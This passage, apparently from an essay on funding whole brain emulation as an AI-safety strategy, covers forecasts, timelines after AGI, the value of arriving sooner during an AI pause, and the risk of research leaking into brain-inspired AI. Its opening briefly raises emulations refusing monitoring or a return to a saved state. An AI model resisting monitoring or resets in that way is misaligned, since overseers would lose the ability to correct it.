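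Rights can conflict with safety too. An emulation with a right to refuse monitoring or a return to a saved state is harder to control if its values have changed. Ordinary punishment may not deter a group whose members don't mind dying, so courts might have to punish the whole group or the people who created it.

*3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of a person share one vote and one set of rights with the original. That would stop anyone from winning an election by copying supporters, but it would also leave each of a thousand copies with a thousandth of a vote, even if they had lived apart for decades and no longer agreed with one another.

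## Deciding whether to fund the attempt

A funder considering emulation research has to ask whether a human emulation could be ready in time to affect how AGI turns out. They also have to ask what the research would give others along the way, because a project that runs out of money halfway will already have published many of its findings.

### Forecasts for flies, mice and people

In early 2026 Schons gave dates and costs for a first convincing emulation of three sizes of brain:

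| Brain | Date | Cost | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Depends on funding and a few technical breakthroughs |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they apply only if a model with under a million neurons has already worked. The human budget looks especially low because Schons thinks mapping the first human brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars at current equipment prices. Those prices would have to fall a long way by the 2040s.

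Better AI may bring these dates forward less than one might expect. Schons points out that the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require handling tissue. If AI made half of a twenty-year programme instant, the other half would still take ten years.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. The late 2040s is therefore an optimistic date for a model of a typical human brain, and a copy of a particular trustworthy lawyer would come later, if at all.

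AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives a later date, a median of 2064, which it credits to Sandberg. To get this date, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, the program did the following:

1. It picked how much detail an emulation needs, usually somewhere near the level of voltages and ion channels, and worked out the computing power required.
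2. It picked a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how quickly computers get cheaper.
3. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious research on scanning to begin, then added about ten years, give or take ten, for the scanning to succeed.
4. It added a much more uncertain delay, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a running model.
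5. It took the date when the last of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience was ready.

Of the futures that produced an emulation, 2.4% had one before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. In about a fifth of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough to run one.

These results assume that emulation is possible at all. Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses" and recommends treating the predictions with great caution. An earlier version, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059 and a 10% chance of emulation before 2040, so changing one set of data changed that chance fourfold.

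In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson complained that the earlier version assumed computing costs would reach a floor by about 2040. Sandberg later tried a curve with no floor, and reports that other curves and data don't change the conclusions drastically.

The model also looks out of date on hardware, which was the last requirement to be met in 56% of its simulated futures. On paper, El Capitan can already run a human brain with five compartments per neuron, and its price of about $600 million is within Sandberg's range. If that level of detail is enough, only scanning and neuroscience still need to advance, and in the model they tended to be ready before hardware. The median would then be somewhat earlier than 2064, but it would depend even more on the guess about neuroscience, which Sandberg considers the hardest part to estimate.

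How much warning people would get also depends on whether the obstacle is hardware or neuroscience. If hardware were the obstacle, emulated animals would work long before emulated people, and governments could see human emulation coming. If neuroscience is the obstacle, Sandberg thinks a breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress.

In 2014 Koene told Muehlhauser that the first draft emulation of a fruit fly's brain was at least 15 to 17 years away, which means 2029 to 2031 at the earliest, so the forecast can soon be tested. He assumed that over the next five years, methods for recording brain activity would improve as quickly as methods for mapping wiring had. Researchers have since mapped the whole fly brain, but there is still no animal in which they can record every neuron.

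Even so, Koene's dates overlap with Schons's, so the expected date has slipped by only a few years since 2014. That is a much better record than Dalrymple's forecast that the worm would be solved by 2020. The fly model that predicts feeding and grooming might generously count as a first draft, although it covers two reflexes and can't learn.

### Forecasts for other kinds of AGI

Forecasts made in late 2026 put AGI much earlier than a human emulation. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil expects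 a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

These forecasts are for different milestones. "Minimal AGI" sounds fairly undemanding, while full automation is demanding because a machine might be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it for that job. But even Erdil's date is several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. In Sandberg's model, emulation had about a one in 40 chance of arriving before 2040. For emulation to come first, AI would probably have to progress more slowly than Erdil expects, and emulation research would have to go about as well as Schons hopes.

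AISafety.info reports that, as recently as 2024, Hanson still expected emulated people to arrive before other cheap AGI, though most researchers think otherwise. The site compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machines would flap their wings. Someone with a mostly working mechanical bird could have used what they had learned to build a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is much simpler. Similarly, researchers who had almost copied a brain might find it easier to build something that used the same principles.

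### How long emulation would take after AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes it for granted that AGI will probably come first, and asks how soon an emulation could follow. Its answer assumes that AI does all the tracing, proofreading and experimental design, so that only the physical work takes much time:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons needs 1–3 months to mature, and at least two batches are probably necessary |
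| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Technicians have to scan at least one brain and compare the emulation with the mouse's behaviour |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Thousands of microscopes can work in parallel, but the tissue still needs weeks of chemical preparation |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, and the ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's very optimistic total is roughly six months, if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. According to the memo, the work could easily take more than a year. A cautious project might also test the process on monkeys before risking a person's brain.

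A superintelligent AI might find a quicker method, but according to the memo, this is unlikely. Any method would still have to extract petabytes of information about one particular brain. One kind of X-ray imaging can show fine detail in preserved tissue without slicing it, but scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years at the speeds achieved so far.

This seems like the weakest part of the memo's case, which by its own account rests on a less than thorough search for other approaches. What people have invented so far is weak evidence of what a superintelligence couldn't invent. The time neurons take to mature is a firmer limit, at least while the project depends on growing them.

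If the memo is right about the delay, designed AI would have had at least six months to improve by the time the first emulation was running, and would also be far cheaper to run. According to the memo, emulation would therefore matter only if governments had agreed to a worldwide pause in AI development that lasted long enough for someone to finish an emulation and get some use out of it.

### What it is worth to arrive sooner

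Someone who spends $100 million on emulation before AGI might shorten the work that remains afterwards. The memo estimates how much by multiplying the time saved by the whole field's early work by the share of that work the $100 million would pay for:

| Years until AGI | Total spending on emulation before then | Share from the $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
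|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The shares hold if the $100 million is added to the spending in the second column. If AGI is further away, the field has more time to do useful work, but the same grant pays for a smaller share of that work. The time saved is therefore at most about 0.3 months, or nine days.

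The savings are small because AI would quickly redo or replace most of what people had worked out before AGI. Physical data might last longer, but a map of a mouse brain helps only if it records the right molecules. According to the memo, there would also be almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away, because so small a field can't hire and train people that quickly.

Nine days would matter only if a pause collapsed at just the wrong time. Suppose a project with the early funding needs T months to build an emulation, and a project without it needs Δ months more. Suppose also that the pause has the same chance, h, of collapsing in any month. The chance that it lasts for T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within the next Δ months is about hΔ. The early funding makes the difference only if both things happen, which has a probability of

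V ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the average pause lasts exactly as long as the work. The formula then becomes Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With a saving of 0.3 months on a twelve-month project, the best case is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Other pauses give lower values:

| Average length of the pause | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner makes the difference |
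|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

A short pause will probably collapse before either project finishes, and a long one will probably give both enough time.

The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure than the best case. It multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that the world could then agree on a pause, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

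Almost all of these numbers are guesses, including the constant chance of collapse and the months saved. The estimate of twelve months of work is somewhat better supported, since it is based partly on how long neurons take to grow. The benefit would be 27 times larger if the two probabilities and the reduction in risk were each 30% instead of 10%, and 37 times smaller if each were 3%. So the final figure is too uncertain to show whether a grant is worthwhile.

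The formula is more useful for showing what would have to change. If $100 million saved three months instead of nine days, the best-case probability would rise from 0.9% to about 8%. Larger grants probably wouldn't achieve this, since the memo estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion only half a month, which is about three times as much time for a hundred times as much money. This is why, according to the memo, $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not be.

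People in the AI industry have proposed slowing AI development, which would give emulation more time. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

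A twelve-month emulation project would need four to six such waits in a row. Amodei opposes a general pause, so this proposal is very different from the one in the memo. A long, secure pause would make emulation much more likely to matter, but it would also make hurrying less valuable, and a funder who expected such a pause could wait for it to begin before funding the work.

The start date of a pause also matters. The memo's twelve-month figure depends on AGI being available to do most of the work. If governments stopped AI development before anyone had AGI, people would have to do that work themselves. Schons's late 2040s date would then be a better guide, and a three-year pause would make little difference.

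### Building something dangerous on the way

Emulation research might also make AGI less safe, even if nobody finishes an emulation. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) discusses Bostrom's version of this worry, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Research on copying brains could first lead to brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's algorithms without copying any individual. Such a machine wouldn't automatically have the compassion that comes with copying a person. It would also be messier than an AI designed from scratch, so its builders would find it harder to choose its values. Someone who thought emulation was the safest kind of AGI might therefore still prefer to promote designed AI, because pursuing emulation could produce brain-inspired AI instead.

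Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to a human brain. In it, a cleanly designed machine is moderately safe, one that is partly like a brain is less safe, and a nearly perfect copy is the safest.

The essay that calls emulation research net harmful makes a similar argument about progress over time:

1. An emulation needs many different things, such as accurate models of each cell type and of how synapses change. Some are much harder to get than others.
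2. Researchers will therefore build many partial emulations before they can build a whole one. These needn't talk or think, and even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
3. If a partial emulation captures something that makes brains powerful, AI developers will use it, and they are better equipped than neuroscientists to do so.
4. A machine can become useful with fewer of these parts than it needs to have human values.
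5. A project will therefore do more and more harm until it has almost everything, and it will probably stop before then.

For example, a laboratory might emulate a mouse as a step towards emulating a human. The emulated mouse would be harmless, but another group could greatly enlarge the model of its cortex, run it faster and train it to do valuable work. That group would have no reason to wait for the laboratory to find out how human values work.

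How bad this is depends on the chance of finishing. For a project with a 5% chance of success to break even, a finished emulation would have to do 19 times as much good as an unfinished one would do harm. If the chance were one in three, it would have to do only twice as much. Nobody knows the chance, but the history of attempts to emulate the worm suggests that it isn't high.

The essay considers some ways to avoid the problem. A single large project could keep everything secret until it had finished emulating a person, but the secrecy would have to last many years, and any of its large staff could leave and take their knowledge elsewhere. Researchers could leave out the rules by which neurons learn, but then the copy might act like a person for only seconds or minutes, and language models can already do most of what such a copy could.

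Researchers could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works, as Sandberg and Bostrom hope. Koene's plan likewise treats pieces of the brain as black boxes. If this is possible, a project could finish an emulation without discovering the principles that would help someone design a brain-inspired AI.

This reply answers Bostrom's worry if the danger comes from general principles. It is less convincing against the essay, because an AI developer could use a black box too. Someone with a model of a piece of cortex that learned well could train it on new tasks without understanding it, much as developers already do with artificial neural networks.

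### How much the leaks would matter

According to the essay, little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far because neuroscience hasn't progressed very far, so there has been little to take. That may be true, but if so, we can't learn much from the past about whether the warning is right.

The memo's much less alarming estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. Its other estimate is that the same money would bring emulation forward by nine days.

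The two estimates may not conflict. In both, a project that makes little progress does little harm. The memo estimates the average effect of a grant, while the essay focuses mostly on the risk from the rare project that gets close to a human emulation. A funder who picks projects for their unusually good chance of success should worry more than the average suggests.

In discussions of the essay, a defender of emulation argued that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are already making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. This is a good point while companies are free to continue, but during a pause, emulation laboratories could become one of the main sources of new ideas for AI. According to the memo, emulation would be useful only during a pause, which is also when its leaks would do the most damage.

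The funder faces a similar problem when deciding which research to pay for. According to the memo, the most valuable work before AGI would be a serious programme to find the update rules, the rules by which a brain learns, though this is also the least likely to succeed. But those rules are near the top of the essay's list of things AI developers would want.

At least one company seems to want them already. The essay says that Flourish has apparently raised $500 million, and quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. The figure comes from an opponent of such research, who hedges it with "apparently", so it is weaker evidence than an announcement from the company or its investors. If the figure is right, Flourish has raised more than ten times the memo's estimate of annual worldwide spending on emulation.

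Such a company would be ready to use anything an emulation project published. But if the company found the brain's algorithms on its own, the project would have much less to reveal. According to the essay, racing to finish an emulation might then make sense, provided nobody had yet turned the algorithms into a dangerous AI.

### Research that might help more than it harms

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably be harmful, but he thinks mapping whole brains would be worthwhile for what the maps could reveal about social drives. AI developers can build a powerful machine without understanding those drives, so they may never be studied unless someone does it deliberately.

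He expects the maps to help much less with making AI more capable. The cortex seems to learn in a similar way throughout, and thousands of smaller studies have already examined its recurring circuits in detail. Copying what one animal has learned would add little, because language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

The essay gives only weak support to the idea that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm. Its writer later said that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and doubted that funders can reliably pick out the safe projects. AI safety researchers have often said they were accepting a small increase in AI capabilities for a large gain in safety, and the gain has often failed to appear. Byrnes replies that funders still have to judge each argument on its merits. That seems right for a project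 with a narrow aim, such as mapping the hypothalamus, but it is harder to apply to a large programme that promises safety, medicine and emulation at once, because its staff can follow whichever aim attracts the most money.

Eth would instead fund tiny probes that could record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He thinks emulation probably needs them, because so much of the brain's processing happens at that scale and tissue in a dish may behave differently. Brain-inspired AI could be built with a more general understanding of the brain, so better probes should speed up emulation more. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), named such probes as one of the two biggest uncertainties about whether emulation would arrive by 2063.

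Suppose that without probes, brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2053. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive in 2045, a year before brain-inspired AI. Eth admits that probes could also help brain-inspired AI overtake designed AI. But he expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together, so a small speedup is more likely to change the order of those two.

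This argument was reasonable in 2017, when many researchers expected AGI to be decades away. If designed AGI arrives before 2040, the order of the other two matters much less. The case for emulation first also relied partly on Hanson's guess that emulated people would think about a thousand times faster than ordinary people and could use that speed to design AGI safely. At five times normal speed, their advantage would be much smaller.

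### Reasons to pay for it anyway

A funder who ignores all these forecasts still has good reasons to support some of the work. Schons argues that a brain emulation would be a new kind of scientific instrument. Researchers could change any neuron, as they can in an ordinary computer model, while keeping much of the realism of a living brain. They could test ideas about mental illness on the emulation before trying them on animals or people.

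Many of these benefits would arrive long before a human emulation. Koene suggested trying artificial replacements for damaged brain tissue in more patients, partly because these devices must do many of the same things as the tools for recording a whole brain. A patient who regained some memory or movement would benefit even if nobody ever built an emulation. People who hope to revive preserved brains are interested for a different reason, and they don't need emulation to come before AGI, as long as the brains stay safe until someone can copy them.

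These reasons are strongest for flies, fish and mice, where the work is cheapest and doesn't require anyone to die. They don't remove the risk of leaks, because a discovery made for medicine is just as useful to an AI developer. Schons would use part of the $100 million for a first small emulation to study how neural wiring changes with experience, which is the most worrying kind of knowledge, according to the essay.

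A fly's learning rules are probably worth less to an AI company than a mammal's. A funder could pay for a fly emulation first, then check how much of the work AI developers had used before deciding whether to fund a mouse emulation.
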